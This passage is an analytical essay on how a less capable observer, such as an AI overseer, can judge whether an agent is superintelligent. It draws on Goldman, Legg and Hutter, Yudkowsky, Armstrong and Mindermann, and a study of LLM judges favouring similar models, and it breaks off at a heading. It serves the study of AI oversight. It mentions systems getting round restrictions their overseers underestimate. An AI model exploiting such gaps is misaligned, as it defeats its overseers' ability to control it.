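# Recognising a superintelligence from its behaviour: what a less capable observer can detect

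## The problem and the terms needed to state it

To recognise a superintelligence from its behaviour, an observer watches, questions or competes with an agent, and has to judge from what the agent does whether it is more capable than the observer. The observer may use any tools and records it has. This is difficult because people ordinarily judge answers by comparing them with the right ones, which a less capable observer often does not know. Capability here means how well an agent achieves goals over a stated range of tasks. A superintelligence is an agent far more capable than the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, which is close to the definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Superintelligence* (2014).

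The question matters for AI risk because the people who build and oversee AI systems need to estimate how capable a system is to decide how far to trust it and how tightly to restrict it. They may rely on restrictions that the system can get round if they underestimate it, or hand it decisions that it will make badly if they overestimate it. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass every human at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, so there may also be little time to correct a wrong estimate.

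### The doctor and the quack

In *Charmides*, Plato put the problem in terms of medicine. Socrates tests Critias's proposal that wisdom is a knowledge of knowledge. A wise man would then know what he knows and does not know, and could examine other people in the same way. If such wisdom existed, nobody could pass himself off as a pilot, a physician or a general, and rulers could give every task to someone who understood it.

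Socrates then asks how this wise man, who knows about knowledge but not about medicine, would tell a true physician from a pretender. Questions about knowledge in general would not help, because medicine is the only thing the physician understands. The examiner has to ask about health and disease, and consider whether what the physician says is true and what he does is right. But Socrates says nobody can follow what a physician says or does without knowing medicine. So only a physician could conduct the examination, and an expert of any kind "will only know his fellow in art or wisdom, and no one else".

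The step to doubt is the claim that nobody can judge a treatment without knowing medicine. A patient who could not walk in March and walks in April has learnt something about the treatment. (Less than he may think, since some patients recover untreated.)

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, built an answer on roughly this point. Alvin Goldman, an epistemologist, asked how a novice who has no time or ability to become an expert could reasonably choose between two self-declared experts who disagree. By an expert he meant someone with a substantial body of true beliefs in a field, well beyond what most people have, and the skill to apply it to new questions. He listed five kinds of evidence open to the novice:

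- the arguments that the rivals give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the rivals by third parties with expertise, including degrees and other credentials;
- the rivals' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Experts' arguments give a novice limited help in judging who knows more, because most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that they belong to the field and the novice cannot tell whether they are true. If one debater answers every objection and the other answers none, the novice can take this as a sign that the first knows more, but Goldman considers it inconclusive. He warns that quickness and polish are less reliable signs, because debaters can be coached in them.

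A novice who judges an expert by agreement or credentials is relying on other experts, whose standing the novice must take on trust. An expert's interests are often easier to find out. Goldman cites a comparison by Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. Knowing an expert's interests helps the novice decide whether to believe them, but the novice learns little from those interests about the expert's ability.

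Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence, though they raise Plato's difficulty again, because the novice has to mark past answers in a field they do not understand. His solution is that whether a statement is esoteric depends on the observer's position, which can change. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. On that day, anyone in the street there can look up and see, so the statement becomes exoteric, meaning that people with no training can check it. Such observations provide an answer key, meaning correct answers that do not depend on the observer's own judgement. If someone's statements of this kind keep coming true, the novice can infer that the person has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is. Similarly, a driver who has no idea what is wrong with a car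 can see that it starts after the mechanic has worked on it. Where there are thousands of possible answers, as in choosing a medicine or a sequence of steps to land a spacecraft on the moon, a correct one is unlikely to be a lucky guess.

Goldman acknowledges that novices seldom have the evidence they need about an expert's track record, and that a juror cannot collect it in the middle of a trial. He adds that once novices have verified a few experts, those experts can train others and vouch for them, so a little direct checking supports a good deal of trust.

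Goldman's novice can rely on professions whose members appraise one another, but an agent that is abler than every human has no human peers to appraise it. Agreement and credentials then reflect only the opinions of other novices, or of other machines whose expertise is equally in doubt. Track records carry over best to a superintelligence, because a novice can see whether a predicted eclipse occurs, whoever predicted it.

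### Capability over a range of tasks

The best-known attempt to define machine intelligence exactly comes from two computer scientists, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this precise they let agent and environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can, and whatever the environment pays for (winning a game, say, or guessing how a coin will fall) is in effect the task. The total reward in any environment can never exceed 1. The agent's score is then

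$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments of this kind that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula adds up the agent's expected reward in every environment in E, giving simple environments more weight than complex ones. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They chose these weights to reflect Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

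Some consequences are easy to accept. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played only chess, gets a very low score. It scores below a crude program that records which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one, because that program gets some reward almost everywhere.

Legg and Hutter also describe a game in which a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is answering yes every time, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. On this account, intelligence is choosing the action most likely to succeed given one's information, so an observer who sees a single outcome may rank the less intelligent player higher.

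The exact formula is less useful to an observer than the idea behind it. No procedure can compute K, so nobody can work out an agent's true score. The length of the shortest program also depends on the computer that runs it, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call the measure "entirely subjective" for this reason. AIXI is the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference computer. They show that changing the reference computer can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and can bring the score of any policy that a computer could carry out arbitrarily close to the maximum.

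The weighting has drawn objections too. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet performance in those at or below 100 almost completely determines the score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. None of these objections rules out judging intelligence by performance over a range of tasks, but a claim that one agent is more capable than another is incomplete unless it specifies the range.

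### Why two agents may have no ranking

Without weights on the tasks, there is still one safe way to compare agents. Agent A is more capable than agent B over a range of tasks if A does at least as well as B on every task in the range and better on at least one. This gives only a partial order, so for some pairs neither agent ranks above the other. For example, Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, but Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers had reworked it. Neither is therefore more capable than the other over a range that includes both versions of the game.

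No policy is superior to another across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is because, for any policy, some environments reward exactly what it does and punish any departure from it. The definition of superintelligence avoids this problem by covering only cognitive tasks, using humans as the comparison, and requiring superiority in "nearly all" cases.

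Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that even this keeps too much of the picture of a ladder with narrow AI at the bottom, humans in the middle and superintelligence at the top. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The possible goals and environments are very numerous, and there is no natural way to sort them into types or weight the types. Someone can always build a formula that gives a system an intelligence of, say, 3.56, but another formula, about as plausible, can give a very different number. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, gives one such formula, which combines scores for ten abilities, including planning, memory and economic throughput, in a weighted geometric mean. Different weights could put the same systems in a different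 order.

AI is likely to be what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence, superhuman at some things and worse than human at others, sometimes within a single field. Their example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Tiny changes that no human can see will make a good classifier mislabel a picture. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers respond consistently to real features of such images that people cannot perceive, so these mistakes do not prove, as critics have claimed, that a classifier understands nothing. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. An absurd mistake therefore does not show that an agent is generally weak, and by the same reasoning a brilliant result on an IQ test does not show that it is generally strong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite the philosopher Susan Schneider's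 warning that people who expect machines to become just like humans before surpassing them may be caught off guard.

The argument is convincing against a single scale for all minds. It is weaker against comparisons over a stated range of abilities, because one agent may be better at all of them. This is more likely when abilities are strongly correlated, and an observer cannot assume that they correlate in machines as they do in people.

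### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that the whole far outperforms any existing system in many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, somewhat as humans are smarter than other animals.

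An observer should notice speed most easily. This takes a clock and work that the observer can judge, since every step lies within human ability. If an agent proves in a minute a theorem that would take a competent mathematician a month, other mathematicians can check the proof at their own pace. Speed at one task shows little by itself, since even pocket calculators are fast at arithmetic. A collective superintelligence would show in the volume and breadth of its work, although from outside a thousand ordinary workers may look just like one very fast worker. Quality is probably the hardest to see. A superintelligence of this kind would have ideas that no human would reach in any amount of time, and a human observer may take such an idea for a mistake or miss it altogether. Its quality becomes visible mainly when its ideas lead to a result that the observer can recognise, such as curing a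 patient or winning a game.

### What makes something a sign

Behaviour is evidence that an agent is more capable only to the extent that a more capable agent is more likely to produce it than one that is not. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the behaviour if the agent is more capable by its probability if the agent is not. Under Bayes's rule, an observer should multiply its prior odds, the odds it gave to the agent being more capable before seeing the behaviour, by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, even impressive behaviour should not change the odds.

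Goldman used the ratio to show why agreement among many experts may count for little. Suppose a follower believes whatever a guru believes. The follower would agree with the guru whether or not the guru was right, so that agreement has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. The same holds for a follower who agrees only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as the figure does not depend on whether the guru is right. David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), replied that the general principle behind this is not always true and that Goldman's formal argument for it needs an illegitimate assumption. But the narrower point, that agreement adds no evidence when it is unrelated to the truth, follows arithmetically from the ratio. By the same reasoning, ten copies of one AI system that give the same answer provide little more evidence than one copy.

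Luck, specialisation and good information are recurring rival explanations for an agent's success. Repeated success quickly makes luck an unlikely explanation. Suppose that an eclipse will be visible from a certain town on exactly one day next year, and a stranger names the day correctly. An astronomer would manage this 99 times in 100, and someone guessing at random once in 365, so the astronomer is about 361 times as likely to be right (0.99 × 365). An observer who began with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the stranger is an astronomer should raise them to 361 to 1,000 after this success, and to about 130 to 1 after a second of the same kind.

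Now suppose that one non-astronomer in a hundred owns an almanac and copies dates from it as reliably as an astronomer calculates them. The ratio for one success drops to about 78. Further successes hardly raise it, because they rule out the guessers but not the almanac owners. The ratio can never pass 100, so the observer's odds stay below 1 to 10 however many eclipses the stranger gets right. To do better, the observer needs a different kind of test, such as a question that the almanac does not cover. Specialisation has the same effect, because an observer cannot tell from a thousand wins at chess whether the player is a generally brilliant agent or a chess computer.

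Six kinds of behaviour are the main candidates for a sign of greater capability:

- The agent brings about results that chance would almost never produce.
- It makes fewer mistakes than the observer, although here the observer does the counting, and commentators at first took AlphaGo's celebrated move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol for a blunder.
- It solves problems that have defeated the observer but whose solutions the observer can check.
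- It wins contests.
- It predicts what the observer will do.
- It forecasts events in the world more accurately than the observer can.

A single striking result could be luck, a win could reflect specialisation, and a good forecast could come from private information. All six kinds of evidence are also better for showing that an agent has an ability than for showing that it lacks one, because an agent can fail at a task it has the skill to do.

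## Inferring ability from results when the goal may be unknown

An observer may be able to recognise intelligence without knowing an agent's goals, even though judging how well the agent achieves them seems to require knowing what they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives an example in *Recognizing Intelligence* (2008). An explorer on another planet finds a gleaming metal machine. Dozens of perfectly meshed gears whir inside it, and large currents run through superconducting cables, which carry electricity without loss. The explorer has no idea what the machine is for, yet seems entitled to conclude that something intelligent made it.

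This puzzled Yudkowsky because he thinks of intelligence as the ability to hit a narrow target among many possibilities, and here the observer cannot see the target. His answer is that the explorer recognises solutions to smaller problems that arise in pursuing many different goals. An alien whose goals last for years will want machines that keep their shape, as hard metal does. An alien that generates force in one place and needs it in another can use gears. Most randomly shaped wheels would jam or fly apart when turned against each other, so chance is unlikely to produce a set that meshes.

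The inference depends on the alien's goals having some regularity. If they changed at random from moment to moment, a clump of dirt would serve them as well as a gearbox, and the explorer would have no reason to single out the gearbox as designed.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that such a machine might even show that its makers were superhumanly intelligent. It could do so if the cables superconducted at room temperature, which human engineers have tried for decades to achieve without success. The gears could not show this, since human engineers make gears.

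Several readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that the explorer has only noticed something that does not occur naturally on Earth. People learnt what a machine looks like by telling man-made things from natural ones. A heap of rubbish looks artificial for the same reason, and an alien who took it for a machine of unknown purpose would be wrong. One reader pointed out that salt normally grows in cubes, so a perfect twelve-sided salt crystal would be suspicious despite being very simple, while a far more complicated heap of mud would not.

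The readers are right that the explorer needs to know what the planet produces unaided. Some of that knowledge carries over from other planets, because metal and rock obey the same physics everywhere. Unintelligent life is harder to rule out. Natural selection has produced eyes and electric eels without intelligence, and alien "bees" might assemble gearboxes by instinct, though their gearboxes would probably all be much alike. The machine shows that some process selected parts for how well they work, but that process may have been slow and mindless.

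### Measuring an improbable result

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, an earlier post, Yudkowsky suggested how to put a number on this kind of improbability. The observer needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from the agent's point of view, and a baseline that gives the chance of each outcome if nobody were steering. The agent's optimisation power is then

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{|\{x' \in \Omega : x' \succeq x\}|}{|\Omega|}$$

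Here Ω is the set of possible outcomes and x is the outcome the agent reached. The top of the fraction counts the outcomes at least as good as x, and the bottom counts all of them. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the observer adds up their probabilities instead of counting them. The result is in bits, and each extra bit means the share of outcomes at least as good as x is half as large. An agent that reaches the second best of eight outcomes shows 2 bits.

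A delivery driver whose route is among the shortest one-millionth of all routes that visit the same addresses has shown about 20 bits, since 2^20 is a little over a million. Ten stops can be visited in 3,628,800 orders. Each order has the same length as its reverse, so two orders normally tie for shortest, and a driver who finds either one shows 20.8 bits. Nobody can show more than that on ten stops, so the task has a ceiling and can't be used to distinguish between agents that reach it. An ordinary laptop can reach it by checking every order.

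The number of bits also depends on the ranking. If the driver only cared about reaching a hospital early, and the route gets there fifth, half of all possible orders do at least as well, so the same route counts as 1 bit.

Changing the baseline matters as much. The 20-bit score compares the driver with someone who picks addresses at random, but real drivers usually go somewhere nearby next. If one in eight of the routes that ordinary drivers choose is as short as this one, the score falls to 3 bits. Yudkowsky notes that people make this kind of adjustment without noticing, and give little credit for a solution that is obvious to them even if no chimpanzee could find it. An observer looking for superhuman ability should compare the agent with human experts, but this limits the scores that the observer can justify. A score of 20 bits against experts means that only about one expert attempt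 in a million is as good, and few fields have a million attempts on record.

Even with the ranking and the baseline settled, bits do not measure difficulty. A reader of Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million ones and zeros. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two outputs qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, although the program is easy to write. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds pleasant. Many more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, although most people would find the task much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task is harder for an agent that tries outputs blindly and learns only whether each one passed. People find it easy because they immediately see a short program that solves it. This reply defends the definition, but an observer still cannot infer intelligence from the number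 of bits.

Bits also don't measure value. A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* supposes a problem where half of all solutions are worth at least 99% of the maximum. One bit is enough to get one of those solutions, and another hundred bits add almost no value. An AI that only wants to stop a coin from landing heads can show only about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then searches the universe to make sure. Results can also overstate ability, since a fool who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account can bring about results that Einstein could not. Yudkowsky reserves the word "intelligence" for optimisation that is efficient and works across many fields, so he would not count a high score in one field as enough.

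Bits also add up across puzzles. A machine that always solves puzzles with eight positions scores 3 bits after one puzzle and 6 bits after two, although it has not become any cleverer. Averaging the bits per puzzle fixes this when the puzzles are alike.

A further objection is that optimisation power measures only how badly chance explains a result, while the likelihood ratio also depends on how well the rival hypothesis, superintelligence, explains it. Suppose the observer knows that any superintelligence working on a certain problem would achieve at least 100 bits, and the agent achieves 10. Chance would do as well only once in 1,024 attempts, so something probably steered the result, but the low score is evidence against the agent being a superintelligence working on that problem.

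### Guessing the goal afterwards

An observer who does not know the goal can always suppose one that makes the result look impressive. For example, if 30 coin tosses produce a jumbled sequence of heads and tails, an observer who supposes that a mind wanted exactly that sequence would credit it with 30 bits of optimisation power.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to count the information needed to specify the guessed goal against the hypothesis that a mind pursued it. Specifying the string takes 30 bits, so the hypothesis of a mind that wanted it takes at least as many bits to state as it explains. If the next thirty tosses give the same string again, the observer has already specified the goal, and the hypothesis now predicts 30 bits that chance would not. In general, the observer uses some of the evidence to infer that there is an agent, some to infer what it wants and some to infer how powerful it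 is. The resulting predictions have to account for more bits than it takes to state all three assumptions.

The observer could predict the second thirty tosses just as well by assuming a device that repeats itself, and should prefer that explanation because it is simpler. The observer can test whether there is a goal or only repetition by interfering. If someone closes a road and the driver still reaches every address by another short route, the observer could have predicted the arrival from the driver's goal but not from a list of the driver's usual turns. Yudkowsky's condition is that the observer can still predict a narrow final result when the steps can be disturbed and cannot be foreseen in detail.

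### Expecting the win without foreseeing the moves

Anyone who could predict every chess move Deep Blue would make could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict them all, but can still be confident of losing. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that when an observer raises their estimate of a chess program's skill, they become more confident that it will win and less confident about its next move.

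Arbital calls this state Vingean uncertainty, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge had tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, sent it back, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

An observer can believe in a player's skill without being able to predict the player's moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky compares Kasparov with Mr. G, a grandmaster who is not a contender for the world title. A weak player asked to guess the next move can only name the best move he can find himself, so he makes the same guess for both men. His belief that Kasparov is stronger must instead affect his prediction of who will win.

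Ability also affects what a surprising move means, as Arbital illustrates with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the observer writes down a probability for every legal move. RandomBlue chooses at random using those probabilities, so the observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs. If RandomBlue plays a move that the observer thought unlikely, the move is probably bad, and the observer expects to win sooner. If Deep Blue plays one, it has probably found something that the observer missed, and the observer should expect a worse result than before.

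Over many games, the observer writes down the probability of each move before the opponent plays it, and an estimate of who will win. Afterwards, the observer checks the games with the most surprising moves. If the opponent won more of these games than the estimates implied, it was seeing things the observer missed. If it won fewer, the surprises were mostly mistakes. The observer has to rely on the final results because, during a game, good moves the observer doesn't understand may look like errors too.

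An unpredictable path to a predictable end is not enough to show intelligence. In a later discussion of *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader pointed out that a long run of fair coin tosses will predictably come out close to half heads, even though each toss is unpredictable. Nobody thinks the coin is intelligent. Chance would produce the same result, so the coin shows almost no optimisation power, whereas someone moving chess pieces at random would lose to Kasparov practically every time.

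The pattern also doesn't appear in very simple games. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* notes that people can explore every possibility in tic-tac-toe. A superintelligence can do no better on the board than a person who knows how to play perfectly, and its moves need not surprise anyone.

### When a blunder may be a good move

All this assumes that Deep Blue's goal is to win. Without that assumption, an observer can't tell which results count as successes.

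Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved how little behaviour reveals when the goal is unknown. They studied how an AI might learn what humans want by watching them, but the same mathematics applies to any observer. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation by how much the agent wants it. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes.

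Even if an observer knows exactly what an agent would do in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour, given a suitable planner. This is because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

Armstrong and Mindermann then describe three extreme explanations that fit any agent:

- The agent wants nothing, and acts as it does regardless.
- The agent wants only to do exactly what it does, and always chooses the best action.
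- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and always chooses the worst action.

So the same complete record of behaviour can come from an agent that never makes a mistake or from one that makes only mistakes, depending on its goal.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the three extreme ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity (shortest program length), as Legg and Hutter did. Given a program that produces the agent's behaviour, a few more lines turn it into any of the three, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds little length. The observer puts a minus sign in front of everything the agent wants, and another inside the planner so that it seeks out the worst instead of the best. The two signs cancel and the behaviour stays the same. These results hold in any programming language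 that can express such operations briefly.

The paper also argues, without a proof, that the explanation people would accept as reasonable is much longer than the extreme ones. It would have to specify every human bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. One reply is that human behaviour is complicated too, so the true combination of goals and biases could still be the shortest way to produce it. An argument similar to the paper's would also imply that physicists cannot separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial state, since one can always write a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. This is a fair reply to the claim about length, but it does not rule out the reversed explanation, which is only a few characters longer than the true one.

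A small case shows how much this matters for judging ability. A stranger is playing chess against a child in a park, and she moves her queen to a square where a pawn can take it for nothing. If she wants to win, this is a blunder. If she wants the child to win, it is a good move. Suppose the observer gives these chances of her making it:

| Player | Wants to win | Wants the child to win |
|---|---|---|
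| Strong | 1% | 90% |
| Weak | 20% | 50% |

Before the player makes the move that loses her queen, the observer thinks she is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the observer is also 90% sure that the player wants to win, then by Bayes's rule the move lowers the probability that she is strong from 50% to 30%. If the observer thinks her two possible goals are equally likely, the move raises it to 57%. Whether losing the queen counts for or against her skill therefore depends on what the observer believes about her goal, which the move alone cannot settle.

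### Assumptions that restore the inference

The simplest remedy is to assume the goal. This is reasonable in games and paid work, where the rules or the contract define success. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods for inferring what people want and believe from what they do, notes that treating the reward as known makes it easier to work out an agent's beliefs. It gives the example of a server who earns 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise.

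The opposite approach is to assume how rational the agent is and infer the goal. A common assumption is that the agent usually picks good actions but sometimes picks worse ones, and does so less often the worse they are. In the version that the survey uses,

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

The left side compares how often the agent chooses actions a and a′ in situation s. Q is the value the agent puts on an action, including the consequences it expects. An agent that chooses a three times as often as a′ values a about 1.1 more (the natural logarithm of 3). The observer learns only the difference between the two values, so it cannot tell how good either action is.

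This equation is of limited use for measuring ability because it fixes in advance how error-prone the agent is. An agent that was twice as error-prone but had twice as much at stake would make the same choices equally often, so an observer cannot distinguish an error-prone agent with a lot at stake from a more reliable one with little at stake. Armstrong and Mindermann add that human mistakes are systematic, which will mislead any method that treats them as random noise. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows, for the most common assumptions of this kind, how ambiguous the goal remains and how far the agent can depart from the assumption before the inference fails.

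People still manage to judge one another, and often agree about who is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that they did not get these from observation alone. With such assumptions, the observer in the park can expect that adults will often let children win but hardly ever lose on purpose to a rival. Yudkowsky's explorer relies on a much weaker assumption, that the alien's goals are fairly stable. The explorer can use it to recognise a good gearbox, but not to tell whether the alien has just made a mistake. Assumptions that work for humans may well fail for an AI, whose goals need not resemble human ones.

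Looking inside the agent can help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one possible pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting as if he held that pair. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. Her call fits two explanations. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have the pair, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his behaviour that he does have it. If Alice were a program, its code might show whether it estimates its chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when they are high or low. But the observer would have to be sure that the part of the code labelled as an estimate is one, and a human brain has no such labels. In practice, people would watch what Alice does when she knows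 Bob's cards, but they would use their normative assumptions to interpret it.

Unknown beliefs cause a similar problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly reveals an agent's world model, its picture of how its surroundings work. Several different actions in a new situation may therefore be compatible with everything the observer has seen. An agent that does badly in the new situation may be less able than it seemed, or it may have a false picture of how that situation works.

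An observer can still set a task and see whether the agent does it. Legg and Hutter's score depends on what the agent does and what the environment rewards, not on what the agent wants. Someone who beats a hundred strong chess players in a row can play chess, whatever her motive. Her motive matters mainly when she loses, because she may not have been trying to win.

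## Counting mistakes when the judge is the weaker party

The simplest way to judge an agent's ability is to count its mistakes. Suppose an observer knows that the agent is trying to answer questions correctly. Without an answer key, the observer has to answer the questions too and count every answer that differs from their own as a mistake. The resulting apparent error rate includes the observer's mistakes as well as the agent's.

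### A judge who is right four times in five

Take questions with two possible answers, such as yes and no. The observer is right with probability a and the agent with probability b, and for now their mistakes are independent, so knowing that one of them got a question wrong tells you nothing about the other. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens at the rate

$$d = a(1-b) + b(1-a) = a + b - 2ab$$

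The table gives the apparent error rates of four agents as two different observers would see them.

| Agent's true accuracy | Apparent error rate, observer 80% accurate | Apparent error rate, observer 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 23% |
| 90% | 26% | 14% |
| 99% | 20.6% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 20% | 5% |

Both observers put the agents in the right order, including agents better than themselves. But even a perfect agent disagrees with the weaker observer whenever that observer is wrong, so no agent in the left-hand column of results can look better than 20%. Rearranging the formula shows what happens to the gaps:

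$$d = (1-a) + (2a-1)(1-b)$$

The rate at which the observer marks the agent wrong is the observer's own error rate plus the agent's error rate multiplied by 2a − 1, where a is the observer's accuracy. For the 80% observer the multiplier is 0.6, so the 9-point gap between a 90% agent and a 99% agent shrinks to 5.4 points. The observer's mistakes also add noise. For the gap to be twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, each agent needs to answer about 50 questions if the observer has an answer key and about 490 otherwise.

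An observer who judges answers by tossing a coin gives every agent an apparent error rate of 50%. An observer who is wrong more than half the time ranks the agents in reverse, because 2a − 1 is negative when the observer's accuracy, a, is below one half. Few people would do that badly on a whole exam, but most subjects contain some questions that mislead nearly everyone.

An observer who knows how often they are right can correct for the distortion by solving the formula for b. For example, an observer who is right 80% of the time and sees an apparent error rate of 20.6% can calculate that the agent is 99% accurate. But small errors in the observer's estimate of their own accuracy change the result substantially. If they wrongly believe they are right 82% of the time, the calculation gives 96%, which quadruples the agent's estimated error rate. If they believe they are right 78% of the time,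 it gives 102.5%, which is impossible.

The same idea is used when one language model, an AI system that produces text, judges another. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes in its estimates how often the judge passes correct answers and how often it passes wrong ones, and lets both rates vary between kinds of answer. According to the paper, most evaluators either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections, such as asking the judge in several ways. The paper's correction is better, but it still requires measuring how reliable the judge is, which normally takes questions with known answers.

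### When the observer and the agent make the same mistakes

It is a strong assumption that the agent's errors are independent of the observer's. An agent that copies the observer's answers, errors included, has an apparent error rate of zero. If the observer is 80% accurate, the copying agent is too, yet it appears 20 percentage points more accurate than an agent that is always right.

The agent's apparent error rate on two-answer questions is its true error rate plus the observer's, minus twice the share of questions that both get wrong. An agent with 90% accuracy can therefore appear to an observer with 80% accuracy to be wrong on 10% to 30% of questions. The rate is 10% if the observer also misses every question the agent misses, and 30% if they never miss the same question.

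The apparent error rate alone can therefore never show that the agent is better than the observer. Whatever the rate is, the agent could be sharing all the observer's mistakes and making some more of its own. A rate of 20.6% is compatible with a true error rate of 0.6% or 40.6%. The apparent rate can show that an agent is worse, since an agent that disagrees on more than 40% of questions with an observer who is right 80% of the time must be wrong more than 20% of the time. To conclude that the agent is better, the observer needs to know or assume something about how their mistakes overlap.

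The overlap can arise without copying, because similar minds find the same questions hard. Suppose an exam has 80 easy questions, which the observer gets right 95% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which it gets right 20% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 80%. One agent has the same accuracy as the observer on each group, and another is right 95% of the time on every question. Even if their mistakes are independent of the observer's within each group, the observer will mark the first agent wrong on 14 of the 100 questions and the second on 23. The better agent scores worse because it is usually right on the hard questions, where the observer is usually wrong.

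Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for this effect in language models. They needed a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Two accurate models agree often even if they have nothing in common. On the model above, two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of questions. An existing measure called error consistency corrects for this:

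$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is how often the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often they would be if their mistakes were independent. Two models that are each 90% accurate, and are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, score 0.5, halfway between independence and complete overlap. Goel and colleagues changed the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and to use the probability a model gives each option instead of only its top choice.

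Thirty-nine models answered 8,707 questions from a hard test covering 14 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. Nine models acted as judges and marked the answers written in the models' own words right or wrong without an answer key. The multiple-choice answers showed each model's true accuracy and how similar it was to each judge.

Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from a much smaller model in the same family and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, though the smaller Qwen model got only 41% of the multiple-choice questions right and the Llama model got 51%.

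Some of the correlation arises because able judges resemble able models. When Goel and colleagues controlled for this by holding the models' accuracy fixed, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. Accuracy also raised the marks from every judge, generally most with the more capable judges, so the verdicts carried information about ability. The experiment cannot prove that similarity causes the favouritism. Proving that would require making a model less like its judge without making it less able.

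Using several AI judges from different companies may not give an observer independent checks. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones overlapped more in their mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Nobody knows whether this pattern continues far beyond human ability. If it does, a panel of strong judges will tend to accept the errors its members share.

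### A weak chess program ranks the world champions

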